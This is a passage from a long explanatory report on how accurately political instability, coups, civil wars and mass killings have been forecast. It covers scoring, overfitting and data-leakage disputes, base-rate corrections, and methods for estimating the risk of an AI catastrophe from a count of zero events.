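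The 0.3% margin is hard to interpret because fewer than 0.4% of the squares have a death in an average month. Nearly all of any forecast therefore consists of correct zeros, and good and bad models get similar scores. Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of varying quality and concluded that the small gaps in score probably reflect sizeable differences in quality. That is plausible, but their results also show that a forecaster has little control over the score. Across the six years, their global model's yearly score worsened as more people were killed in the region, with a correlation of more than 0.999 between the two.

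The forecasts for 2024–2025 provide a cleaner test, and the VIEWS team ranked the Munich models first among the grid-level entries. But like the forecasts to 2050, the Munich models were better at predicting where people would die than when. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, they predicted almost no chance of violence before a significant number of people died there.

A score based on deaths also rewards accuracy about wars that everyone already knows of. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a newer model with VIEWS as the benchmark to beat, counted deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than the next four places combined: Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, and Russia. All five were involved in large-scale fighting before the period began.

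### Coups and other irregular changes of leader

Coup forecasts have to predict onset, because coups are too brief for forecasters to predict their continuation. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe forecasting the removal of leaders through coups, rebellions or mass protests for the Political Instability Task Force. Each forecast covered six months, and during 2015 they issued a new one every month, between five days and two weeks after its period had begun. They combined seven models, each based on one explanation of why leaders fall, and report high out-of-sample accuracy.

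The probabilities were low even for the countries most at risk. Beger, Dorff and Ward made their first published forecasts in May 2014, for the middle of that year (*Irregular leadership changes in 2014*, 2016). Thailand had a coup that same month, and their estimate for it had been 9%. When a reader of their blog pointed out that this implied a 91% chance of no coup, Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate (Predictive Heuristics, *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting*, 2014). Their data had 45 irregular leadership changes in about 27,000 monthly observations, or 0.17%.

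That comparison is too generous, because the 9% covered six months and the 0.17% covers one month. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's estimate was about nine times as high. That is still a useful warning, and a baseline that gave every country 1% would not have ranked Thailand above the others.

The forecasters did less well on Yemen, where Houthi rebels forced the president from office in early 2015. Their list for January to June, in Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), ranked Burkina Faso first at 5.8%, followed by Egypt, Ukraine and India.

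Thailand and Yemen are only two cases, and collecting enough for a firm conclusion would take a long time. At the rate in the forecasters' data, the world has fewer than two irregular changes in an average half-year. Issuing forecasts every month does not solve this, because six-month forecasts that start a month apart cover mostly the same events. Luck in forecasting a single coup could determine whether a year's forecasts beat the base rate.

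### Language models and human forecasters

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. The models received 60 days of conflict data for each case and had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 21% of cases.

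The researchers compared ways of making a model check its own reasoning, but their figures also allow a comparison with a baseline. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. After calibration, Llama scored about 0.166 with every checking method, the same as a forecaster who said 21% every time.

With the best method, Llama predicted 68% of escalations, up from 39%. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that were right, rose from 0.28 with no checking to 0.38. But predicting escalation in every case would have scored 0.35, which is well within the margin of error of the method's score.

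In an earlier test, Nemkova and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the monthly trend of conflict in five countries from 2020 to 2024. Using only its training data, it was right about Sudan 75% of the time, but its other scores show that it gave the same answer there every month, which is in effect a no-change forecast. The models in both tests are about two years old or more, and much stronger ones are now available, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

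AI forecasting has improved quickly on broader tests. *ForecastBench* (2024) compared language models with people on questions from many fields. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a Brier score of 0.096. The best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported an AI system that matched the superforecasters on this benchmark.

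Some of the benchmark's questions are about conflict. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), one type asks whether a country will have more events of a given kind over 30 days than its monthly average for roughly the past year. This question is well designed because it uses the historical average as the threshold. But the headline scores combine it with questions about share prices, interest rates and the temperature at French weather stations, so a system could match the superforecasters overall without being good at predicting wars.

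### How much better could forecasts get?

In 2017 the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann warned against expecting too much from conflict prediction. Mittermaier and colleagues cite their article for two of the main difficulties, that data on the causes of war vary widely in quality and that political shifts can make past lessons obsolete. Thomas Chadefaux, another political scientist, questioned whether conflict is regular enough to predict at all. Despite their doubts, Weidmann helped judge the first VIEWS competition and Chadefaux entered it.

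Those who run the forecasting systems were more optimistic. In the same year, Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on forecasting, that prediction had "now fully reached peace and conflict research". Nygård and colleagues later argued that forecasts are worth publishing even when they fail, because a theory of war that cannot predict anything a few years ahead may not be much of a theory. They also thought it unreasonable to demand that a model predict every conflict. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* acknowledges that most of the progress has been in predicting the continuation of war and peace, and that sophisticated models still miss changes in violence.

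So far, the sceptics have been closer to the truth about onset and escalation, but that may not continue. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that some of what looks random may only be missing information, such as what the leaders of an armed group intend to do. Better data could reduce that kind of error, but would help less with causes that change over time. For now, the forecasts are more useful to an agency choosing ten countries for a five-year programme than to one deciding which month to evacuate its staff.

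For a catastrophe caused by AI, the no-change baseline is that none will happen this year. That forecast has been right every year so far and will stay right until a catastrophe happens, so a good score against it would mean very little. A better test would be whether a forecaster can predict something that already varies, such as the yearly number of serious AI incidents, more accurately than by repeating last year's figure or extending the recent trend.

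## Which variables helped, and how was overfitting caught?

Instability models got most of their accuracy from a country's type of government, its poverty and the time since its last crisis. Dozens of other suspected causes of war added little once a model included these three, even when their link with war was statistically significant. More complicated statistical methods rarely helped either, and several studies that reported large gains from them contained errors. Other researchers found most of these errors by reading the original code and testing the models on later years.

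### Why a significant variable can be useless for forecasting

A variable can have a statistically significant relationship with war, meaning one so strong that chance alone would rarely produce it, and still be of little use for forecasting. In an invented example, half of 7,500 country-years come from mountainous countries and have 94 war onsets, a risk of 2.5%. The flatter half have 56, a risk of 1.5%. Chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand tries, so the link between mountains and war is clearly significant. But a forecaster who knew only the terrain would have an AUC of about 0.56, little better than guessing, and could not put any country's risk above 2.5%.

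Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that research on civil war had this problem. They examined two of the most influential models. James Fearon and David Laitin explained civil war by conditions that favour rebels over the state, such as poverty, a large population and rough terrain. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler stressed the money that rebels can raise, for example from natural resources. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke compared each variable's statistical significance with its predictive power, meaning how much accuracy a model loses without it. They concluded that significance was a misleading guide, and that the field could say little more about the onset of war than that income per head and population matter. Blair and Sambanis, in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, report that the Fearon-Laitin forecasts were surprisingly inaccurate and that the Collier-Hoeffler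 forecasts were not much better.

*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) then tested the Fearon-Laitin model on a decade its designers had not seen, using the model as it stood in 1999 to forecast onsets from 2000 to 2009. The model flagged most of the 33 onsets only when the cut-off was so low that false alarms far outnumbered the onsets. Its AUC was 0.65 for the whole decade and ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 for single years, which had two to seven onsets each.

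The test was harsh in two ways. Ward and colleagues used each country's 1999 characteristics for the whole decade. They also let each country's probability accumulate until that country had an onset, so Nigeria's rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. A country with no onset could therefore count as a false alarm several years in a row. They calculated that the model predicted 81 onsets, when 33 occurred, but adding up accumulated probabilities counts the same risk repeatedly. The model's probabilities for 2000, before anything had accumulated, add up to about two onsets. At that rate the total for the decade would be about 20, which is fewer than the 33 that occurred.

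Fearon and Laitin set out to explain civil wars and made no forecasts, so these scores do not refute their theory. The scores do show that a list of significant causes is a poor basis for a warning system.

### Which variables survived

Goldstone and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a variable only if it made their model more accurate. They then compared their four variables with Fearon and Laitin's on the same 115 onsets and 335 stable controls.

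| Type of onset | Correctly classified with Fearon and Laitin's variables | Correctly classified with the four variables |
|---|---|---|
| All instability | 71.3% | 81.7% |
| Civil wars | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Adverse regime changes | 79.2% | 87.5% |

Across the three sets of controls, Fearon and Laitin's variables missed an average of 32 onsets, and the four variables missed an average of 21. Fearon and Laitin's variables did worst on civil wars, the only events they were meant to explain.

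The comparison favours the four variables, though, because Goldstone and colleagues picked them, and designed their regime categories, to do well on almost exactly these onsets. Fearon and Laitin did not choose their variables this way. A fair test would use only onsets after 2004, when the four-variable model also did badly.

Goldstone and colleagues dropped most of the variables from the academic literature. They list 38 that were not significant when added to the four in their model, and describe the list as partial. The list includes income per head, inequality, inflation, oil exports, ethnic diversity, corruption, mountains and the share of young people in the population. It also includes trade openness, although that was one of only three variables in the task force's first model, alongside democracy and infant mortality.

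A variable that predicts well alone can still drop out of a model because it duplicates another. Baillie and colleagues tested each candidate variable alone and found that income per head, life expectancy, infant mortality and regime type predicted best. Life expectancy and infant mortality have a correlation of −0.86, so adding one to a model that already includes the other improves it little. Both groups' models included infant mortality, but this does not mean that infant deaths cause civil wars. Baillie and colleagues suggest that it is a proxy for something broader, such as how well a country meets people's basic needs. With slightly different data, the models might have included life expectancy instead, and their forecasts would have been much the same.

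### Was regime type partly measuring violence?

Regime type was the most powerful variable and the hardest to measure cleanly. James Vreeland objected that the Polity coders counted some low-level violence as factionalism, which would mean that information about the outcome leaked into the predictor.

Goldstone and colleagues responded to this objection by adding measures of civil violence and protest from a separate source, the Banks Cross-Polity Survey. If factionalism had merely stood in for unrest, its estimated effect should have shrunk sharply. The effect barely changed, and the model's overall accuracy stayed the same. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but its strength depends on how well the Banks survey records minor violence. If the survey misses voter intimidation, for example, adding its measures can't correct for it.

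A second overlap is between regime type and the outcome. An adverse regime change is usually defined by a six-point fall on the Polity index, and a full autocracy is already too near the bottom to fall that far. Its risk of this kind of crisis is therefore low almost by definition. This probably helps to explain why Goldstone and colleagues found that the odds of an adverse regime change were 157 times as high in factional partial democracies as in full autocracies. For civil war, whose definition does not involve Polity scores, the odds were 28.5 times as high. That is still a very large effect, so the definition cannot account for most of it.

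Baillie and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's definition ties regime changes to regime type. They argue that this doesn't harm a forecast as long as coders settle a country's regime type before the forecast is made, though it makes regime type harder to interpret as a cause. Their argument is sound for a user who wants to rank countries, but it doesn't show that a government could reduce its risk of war by reforming its institutions.

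### Simple models against complex ones

Goldstone and colleagues write that the task force had expected each type of crisis to need its own model, with many variables, their rates of change and the interactions between them. None of this improved on the simple four-variable model, and neither did replacing categories with continuous measures.

Baillie and colleagues tried to find how small a model could be. They first scored each candidate variable alone on ten randomly chosen years between 1975 and 1999, repeating the draw 200 times. They kept the best variable, tried adding each remaining candidate to it, and continued this way until the improvement was no longer significant. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would give about 0.02.

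| Model for one year ahead | Average score |
|---|---|
| Regime type | 0.055 |
| + infant mortality | 0.093 |
| + years since the last crisis | 0.108 |
| + change in population | 0.120 |

The researchers stopped at three variables because the gain from a fourth was not significant at their strict threshold of one in a thousand. That stopping point is somewhat arbitrary, because a difference in this kind of test becomes more significant as researchers run more simulations. By a rough calculation, the fourth variable would have passed with 400. The case for stopping was much clearer for forecasts two years ahead, where the fourth variable raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.116.

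The same researchers also tried lasso regression, which considers all the candidate variables at once and removes those that contribute too little. It kept 11 variables on average, but a different set for each draw of years. This is a warning sign of overfitting, because real causes should not change from one draw to the next. On forecasts from 2000 to 2015, the one-year lasso models scored 0.038 and the three-variable model scored 0.078. The two-year versions tied at 0.084.

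Blattman (2012), in *can we predict local conflict*, similarly found that models with few factors forecast local violence two years ahead better than models with many factors and interactions. His best forecasts identified up to 75% of conflicts, but the data covered only two rounds of observation.

Baillie and colleagues argue that earlier models with five or more variables were probably overfitted. The number of variables is only a rough guide to overfitting. Their own "three-variable" model has six weights, because regime type has five categories and needs four weights by itself. They also took those five categories from Goldstone and colleagues, who designed them after a long search through data that ran to 2003. A model with ten variables fixed in advance may be less overfitted than one with three variables chosen after trying a hundred.

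### The first outside check

King and Zeng began the outside scrutiny of instability models in 2001. The task force had built its first model on data from 1955 to 1994 and reported no results for other years, according to a survey of earlier models by Baillie and colleagues. King and Zeng reanalysed the task force's data, built a six-variable model on the years up to 1990, and tested it on 1991–1998. They also found that the task force's probabilities were too high because it had not corrected for its sampling. A test on later years would have exposed that error only if someone had compared the number of predicted failures with the number that occurred.

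### The random forest dispute

The most instructive example is the random forest, a method that averages the results of hundreds of decision trees. The algorithm builds each tree from a random part of the data, and each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a certain level. A forest can find complicated patterns that logistic regression misses, but it can also nearly memorise the cases it learned from.

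In 2016, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War* that a random forest predicted civil war onsets far better than three forms of logistic regression. They used 90 variables and 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000, and reported an AUC of 0.91 for the forest. They also reported that the forest correctly predicted nine of 20 onsets in new data from Africa and the Middle East for 2001–2014. Other researchers soon cited the result as evidence that machine learning could transform the field.

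The journal, *Political Analysis*, received two independent letters about the article in 2017. They grew into the journal's first replication forum, as its editor describes in *Adventures in Replication* (Gill, 2019). One letter became Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, which identified two separate errors.

The first error involved cross-validation. In the usual version, an analyst divides the cases at random into ten groups, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. Analysts use the procedure both to tune a model, by choosing the settings that score best, and to estimate how well it will do on new cases. One round of cross-validation cannot do both, because the best settings scored well partly by happening to suit those test groups, so their score is too high an estimate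 for new cases.

Muchlinski and colleagues used cross-validation only to tune the forest. They then had the tuned forest predict the same country-years it had learned from and reported the result as a cross-validated score. The mistake is easy to make because their software's prediction command uses the training data by default. The AUC of 0.91 therefore measured how well the forest reproduced its training data.

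To measure the effect of such mistakes, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg created 2,000 artificial cases, 5% of them with an event, and 90 predictors unrelated to the event. No method can predict events from such data, so the AUC should be 0.5. Correct procedures scored close to that. The procedure from the 2016 article scored much higher. So did a procedure with a subtler mistake, which discarded most of the cases without an event before dividing the data and so left the test groups with an unrealistically high share of events.

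They then repeated the analysis on the civil war data, training the forest on 1945–1989 (88 onsets) and testing it on 1990–2000 (28 onsets). Its precision-recall score was 0.43 on the training years and 0.07 on the later ones. Some of the drop may reflect drift, since the split falls at the end of the Cold War. But the 0.43 didn't measure forecasting ability, because it was computed on the data used to train the forest. The 0.07 is still more than four times the base rate of 1.5%, so the forest had some predictive skill.

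The second error was that the code compared the outcomes for 2001–2014 with 737 values drawn at random from the forest's predictions for 1945–2000. A comment in the code reads "Selecting random samples to make pred and actual lengths equal". A prediction for Norway in 1962 might thus have been compared with the outcome for Mali in 2012. Nobody could have run the forest on the new data, because the file contained only eight predictors, under names that did not match the original 90. The claim of nine correct onsets out of 20 had no basis, and the corresponding author could not supply further code or data to clear the matter up.

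Neunhoeffer and Sternberg stress that they could hardly have found these problems without reading the article alongside the code.

After the corrections, the article by Muchlinski and colleagues no longer contained a valid test that favoured the random forest. In a reply, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, they defended their conclusions by pointing out, correctly, that a fraudulent paper can replicate perfectly and that a paper that fails to replicate can still reach the right conclusion. Their claim about the random forest still needed evidence from elsewhere.

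### Leaks in the other civil war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched for every study that claimed complex machine learning beat logistic regression at predicting civil war. They found four, all from leading political science journals, and all four had data leakage.

In three of them the leak came from imputation, the practice of filling gaps in the data with estimates. Suppose a country's income for 1998 is missing and a civil war began there that year. If the imputation program can use the whole table, including the outcomes, it will fill in a low income because countries with new wars tend to be poor. The forecasting model then "predicts" the war from that low income. An analyst can prevent this by separating the test cases first and filling their gaps without using their outcomes.

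A third problem with the 2016 article was that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed their training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood in 2017 and Wang in 2019 both reused an imputed dataset incorrectly. Wang was correcting the random forest article, and fixed one leak but kept another. In the fourth study, Kaufman and colleagues in 2019 included variables that were close substitutes for civil war itself, and reported nearly perfect accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this kind of mistake to predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs.

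With the leaks repaired, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, adds that leaks affected the logistic regressions too. A leak can therefore distort a comparison even if both models receive the same faulty data, because a more flexible model has more ways to use the leaked information.

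As in the earlier dispute, readers could not have found the errors from the text of the articles alone. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan's first account of the work, explains that they found them by reading the code published with each paper. They now recommend that researchers complete a standard form for every predictive study, giving a specific argument for why each type of leak is absent. Leaks also occur outside civil war research. Their survey found reviews reporting leaks in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security, affecting 329 papers in total.

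Machine learning may still be useful for forecasting conflict. The studies had only about a hundred onsets to learn from, and a flexible method needs far more to separate real patterns from coincidences. It has a better chance with monthly data on thousands of small areas, where the Munich models beat simple baselines.

### A dispute about scoring

Building a model on old cases and testing it on new ones does not protect against a faulty measure of accuracy. Blair and Sambanis had argued that a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate predicted civil war onsets better than several models built without theory, and better than one based on slow-moving national conditions. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) went through that research step by step in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and found several important mistakes.

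The main one concerned the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of onsets a model catches against its share of false positives at every possible cut-off. With few onsets, the curve rises in large steps. Blair and Sambanis had fitted a smooth curve to it and measured the area under that instead, a technical choice that few readers would have thought to question. The two areas can differ noticeably. When Beger and colleagues used the unsmoothed curves, the theory-based model lost its lead and some of the rival models did better.

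### How to read a score of 0.95

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest, using data from 2000 to 2023. If this were the AUC for new onsets in future years, it would be far better than anything else in the field.

The score may be less impressive than it looks. The dataset has 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, a rate of 11.4%, or six times the task force's rate for onsets. One would expect a rate that high if the researchers counted continuing crises as well as new ones, although a much broader definition of instability could also produce it. Continuing crises are so easy to predict that Bowlsby and colleagues scored almost as high using only past instability. The abstract doesn't specify whether the score applies to onsets.

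It also leaves out how the researchers chose their test cases, which matters just as much. If they assigned country-years to the training and test data at random, they could have trained the forest on Syria in 2014 and 2016 and then tested it on Syria in 2015. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a leak unless the goal is to fill in missing years for known countries.

The dataset covers 265 countries and territories, more than the roughly 250 on the standard international list. World Bank tables, one of the study's sources, mix countries with rows for regions and income groups. If some regional or income-group rows remained in the data, the model could easily have ranked them as stable, which would have raised the AUC without improving any forecast a user might need.

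### The tests that found the errors

| Test | Error it catches | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each variable's significance with its predictive power | Significant variables that do not help a forecast | Ward, Greenhill and Bakke on two civil war models |
| Train on early years, test on later ones | Memorised training data, and drift | Neunhoeffer and Sternberg: score fell from 0.43 to 0.07 |
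| Run the whole procedure on meaningless predictors | Any step that creates accuracy out of nothing | Neunhoeffer and Sternberg: high scores on artificial data |
| Read the code alongside the article | Mislabelled predictions and faulty imputation | Kapoor and Narayanan: leaks in four of four studies |
| Recalculate the score in the standard way | Results that depend on the measure | Beger and colleagues: the ranking of models changed |
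| Run a simple model on the same cases | Complexity that adds nothing | Baillie and colleagues: three variables matched or beat the lasso |

Another such test is to add a direct measure of a suspected influence to the model. Goldstone and colleagues did this with violence, and the result supported their original model.

Even a test on held-out data becomes less reliable with repeated use. Ward and colleagues warn of "second-order over-fitting", in which researchers adjust their models until they do well on one particular set of test cases. Suppose a team tries 50 models with no predictive power on a test period with 20 onsets. By chance, each should place about four onsets in the top fifth of its ranking. But if the models' results are independent, there is a roughly 80% chance that at least one will place eight or more there. If the team publishes only that model, its test will look sound,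 and a reader of the code may find nothing wrong.

Ward and colleagues think the risk of overfitting is greatest with few cases, many variables and short time series, conditions that describe most instability research. They recommend testing a model on data that did not exist when it was built. Only about two onsets occur worldwide each year, so collecting 20 new ones would take about a decade.

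## What goes wrong when a model gets the base rate wrong?

A model with the wrong base rate can still rank countries correctly, but its probabilities may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Instability researchers can correct this error because they know roughly how often instability begins, but analysts of AI catastrophe have no such figure. For an event that has never happened, the standard methods can give a risk for next year of about 1% or above 30%, depending on what the analyst counts.

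### Why most warnings are false

In the test on 1995–2004, Goldstone and colleagues treated the top fifth of their ranking as warnings. These were the results for all 1,246 country-years:

| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%. But only 18 of the 251 flagged country-years had an onset, or 7%. A historian could use the 86% to judge how often the model gave warning of the crises that happened, but a foreign ministry needs the 7% to judge how likely a crisis is in a country the model has just flagged.

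A 7% risk is about four times the base rate of 1.7%, and 24 times the rate among unflagged countries. The warnings were therefore informative, even though 233 of them were false positives, about 13 for every onset caught. Acting on such a warning makes sense if the action would prevent harm worth more than 14 times what the action costs.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events. The model classified 81% of country-years correctly, but a forecast of no onset anywhere would have been right 98% of the time. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* notes that a model that never predicted a mass killing would be about 99% accurate but useless for preventing them.

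False positives are so common because quiet country-years vastly outnumber onsets. The model flagged 86% of the country-years with an onset and 19% of those without, so a flag multiplies the odds of an onset by 86/19, or about 4.5. If those two percentages stay the same, the chance of an onset after a flag depends entirely on the base rate:

| Base rate | Chance of an onset after a flag |
|---|---|
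| 25% | 60% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1.7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

Models of mass killing have the same difficulty. The Early Warning Project tested its model retrospectively on 4,169 country-years starting in 1994, which included 33 onsets. The model had a respectable AUC of 0.85, and 71% of the onsets occurred in countries with a forecast risk of at least 4%. But that cut-off also produced about twenty false positives per onset, and correct warnings did not outnumber false ones at any cut-off. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) checked published genocide forecasts for 2011–2015 and found that they caught between 33% and 50% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of non-cases. A flag from those forecasts therefore multiplied the odds of genocide by roughly three to five.

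At a base rate of 1.7%, a flag would have to multiply the odds of onset by 58 to indicate a 50% chance, and none of these models comes close. Valentino (2016), in *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a report for the task force, attributes the high ratio of false to true positives to slow-changing risk factors such as population and infant mortality. A country that looks dangerous one year usually looks dangerous the next, so a model can wrongly flag it for years in a row.

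A model's probabilities can be right even if it rates a country as high-risk for years and nothing happens. The Early Warning Project's model put Sierra Leone's risk above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and no new mass killing began. If the true risk had been 10% in each two-year period, the chance of ten years without a new mass killing would have been 59%. A fair check needs outcomes from many countries with similar forecasts.

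### Correcting a sample with too many onsets

Goldstone and colleagues built their model on a sample with three controls for every onset, so the share of onsets was the 25% in the first row of the table above. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, show how much work a case-control sample like this can save. Their example is a dataset on pairs of countries with 303,814 yearly observations, only 1,042 of them at war. Researchers who keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful observations can avoid up to 99% of the cost of collecting new variables while losing little information.

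The probabilities from such a sample need correcting. Onsets make up 1.9% of real country-years, so the real odds are about 1 to 52. In the sample the odds are 1 to 3, which overstates them by a factor of 52/3, or about 17. If the researchers chose the quiet country-years at random, this factor is the same for every country.

King and Zeng's correction changes only the model's constant term, the part of the score that is the same for every country. The analyst subtracts

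ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ],

where τ is the share of events in the world and ȳ is their share in the sample. With τ = 0.019 and ȳ = 0.25, the expression in square brackets is about 17, and subtracting its logarithm has the same effect as dividing every country's odds by 17.

| Probability from the sample | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

A wrong base rate changes the estimated odds for each country but leaves the order of the countries the same. In the task force's early forecasts for Brazil and Somalia, leaving out the base-rate correction inflated the odds by a factor of about 20, according to King's figures.

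Readers can make the same mistake with the 2010 model. Goldstone and colleagues report that 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of their sample had an onset two years later, but a quarter of all cases in that sample were onsets. Dividing the odds by 17 to correct for this lowers the figure to about 28%.

Even the 28% is approximate, because King and Zeng's formula requires researchers to select events and controls independently, either at random or by taking all of them. Goldstone and colleagues' matched controls do not meet that condition. Matching also removes the differences in risk between regions that a real forecast needs, so they re-estimated the model without matching before applying the correction.

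King and Zeng also describe an error in the opposite direction. When events are few, ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability, even if the sample is representative. In the simplest case they analyse, the shortfall as a share of the true probability is about one divided by twice the number of events. That is under half a percent with 141 onsets, but 5% with ten and 10% with five. Adding thousands of country-years without an onset hardly reduces the shortfall.

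### The base rate depends on what counts

The correct base rate for an instability model depends on the period each forecast covers, the definition of the event and the list of eligible countries.

In 2017, the Early Warning Project switched from forecasting one year ahead to two. Its *Methodology* explains that two years better suits the time needed for further analysis and prevention, and that onsets are easier to forecast when they are less rare. Doubling the period roughly doubles the base rate, so a 4% risk under the new system is about the same as a 2% risk under the old one. The difference is larger over longer periods. In Goldstone and colleagues' test, about 11% of the country-years in the top tenth had an onset in the year being forecast. A risk of 11% a year adds up to about 45% over five years, which fits their separate estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top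 tenth become unstable within five years.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) compares an annual rate with a two-year forecast. It states that about 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing in any given year and that the model predicts a similar number, with an average risk of 1.6%, but the 1.6% covers two years. At 1.4% a year, 168 countries would have nearly five onsets in two years, while the model's forecasts add up to fewer than three. The forecasts may still be right, because onsets have been rarer in recent decades. The project's test period, which starts in 1994, had 33 onsets, a rate of 0.8% a year or 1.6% over two years.

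The same comparison suggests that the project's 2020 model overestimated the risk. In that test, the forecasts averaged 3% for country-years without a mass killing in the next two years, which were nearly all of them. A mass killing began within two years in only about 1.6% of all country-years, so the forecasts were nearly twice the actual rate. One likely reason is that the model was trained partly on data from earlier decades, when mass killings began more often. None of the project's four assessments of the model compared the average forecast with the actual rate.

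The definition of the event can change the base rate even more. The task force first set out to study collapses of central authority, which began in under 0.3% of country-years. Its wider definition raised the base rate to 1.9%. For mass killings, the definition in Valentino's report requires 1,000 civilian deaths over a whole episode and counts only killing by the state. The Early Warning Project requires 1,000 deaths within a year, but since 2017 it has also counted killing by rebels and militias.

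The two groups also differ on which countries they include. The task force's model excludes countries already in a crisis. The Early Warning Project includes countries with a mass killing under way and forecasts whether another will begin, with a different perpetrator or a different group of victims. In its test, 55% of onsets occurred during another mass killing. Excluding countries with a mass killing under way would lower the base rate, because it would remove a much larger share of the onsets than of the country-years.

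### Estimating a rate from zero events

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe also needs to specify how many people must die or lose power, by what date, and through which kinds of system. Even under a precise definition, no such catastrophe has occurred. Statisticians have two standard methods for estimating a rate from a count of zero.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) shows that the limit is approximately 3/n for small p. After 100 trials without an event, a rate above 3% per trial is therefore hard to believe, but the true rate could be anywhere below that, including zero.

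Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of the chance that an event will occur in the next trial. After s events in n trials, that chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if there have been none. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. About 5,000 years of recorded sunrises leave a chance of one in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

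For AI, the analyst must first decide what a trial is. In this table the numbers of models and deployments are invented.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials next year | Laplace: chance per trial | Laplace: chance next year | Upper limit for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the 1956 workshop that founded the field | 70 | 1 | 1 in 72 | 1.4% | 4% |
| Years since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 17% | 53% |
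| AI models released | 1,000 | 200 | 1 in 1,002 | 17% | 45% |
| Deployments of AI in a product or organisation | 10 million | 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 33% | 78% |

The chance per deployment is tiny, but the chance for the year is the highest in the table because next year will have so many deployments. After n trials with no events, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) for at least one event in the next m trials. If the number of deployments per year had been constant for ten years, next year's chance would be about 9%, almost the same as from counting the ten years directly. Counting smaller units is therefore no more reassuring. Next year's chance depends mainly on how fast the number of trials is growing.

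Laplace's starting assumption matters just as much. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assigned some probability to a regularity having no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the chance of an exception, after n observations without one, then falls in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. If the analyst starts with a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is impossible, the estimate from 70 years without one drops from 1.4% to about 0.02%, and the estimate from four such years drops from 17% to 3%.

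The number of categories can also change the answer. *A Natural Law of Succession* gives the general form of Laplace's rule, in which an outcome that has never occurred in n observations gets a probability of 1/(n + k) when there are k possible outcomes. After ten years without a catastrophe, an analyst who distinguishes only catastrophe from no catastrophe gets a probability of catastrophe of 1/12, or 8%. An analyst who divides catastrophe into accident, misuse and loss of control gets 1/14 for each, which adds up to 3/14, or 21%, without having learned anything about AI.

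Some catastrophes also could not appear in the record, because nobody would be left to record them. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction. They used the ages of planets to correct for this in the case of natural disasters, and concluded that such events destroy a planet like ours less than once in a billion years. No comparable data exist for AI. Smaller AI disasters would leave people to record them, so decades without one still count as evidence that they are rare.

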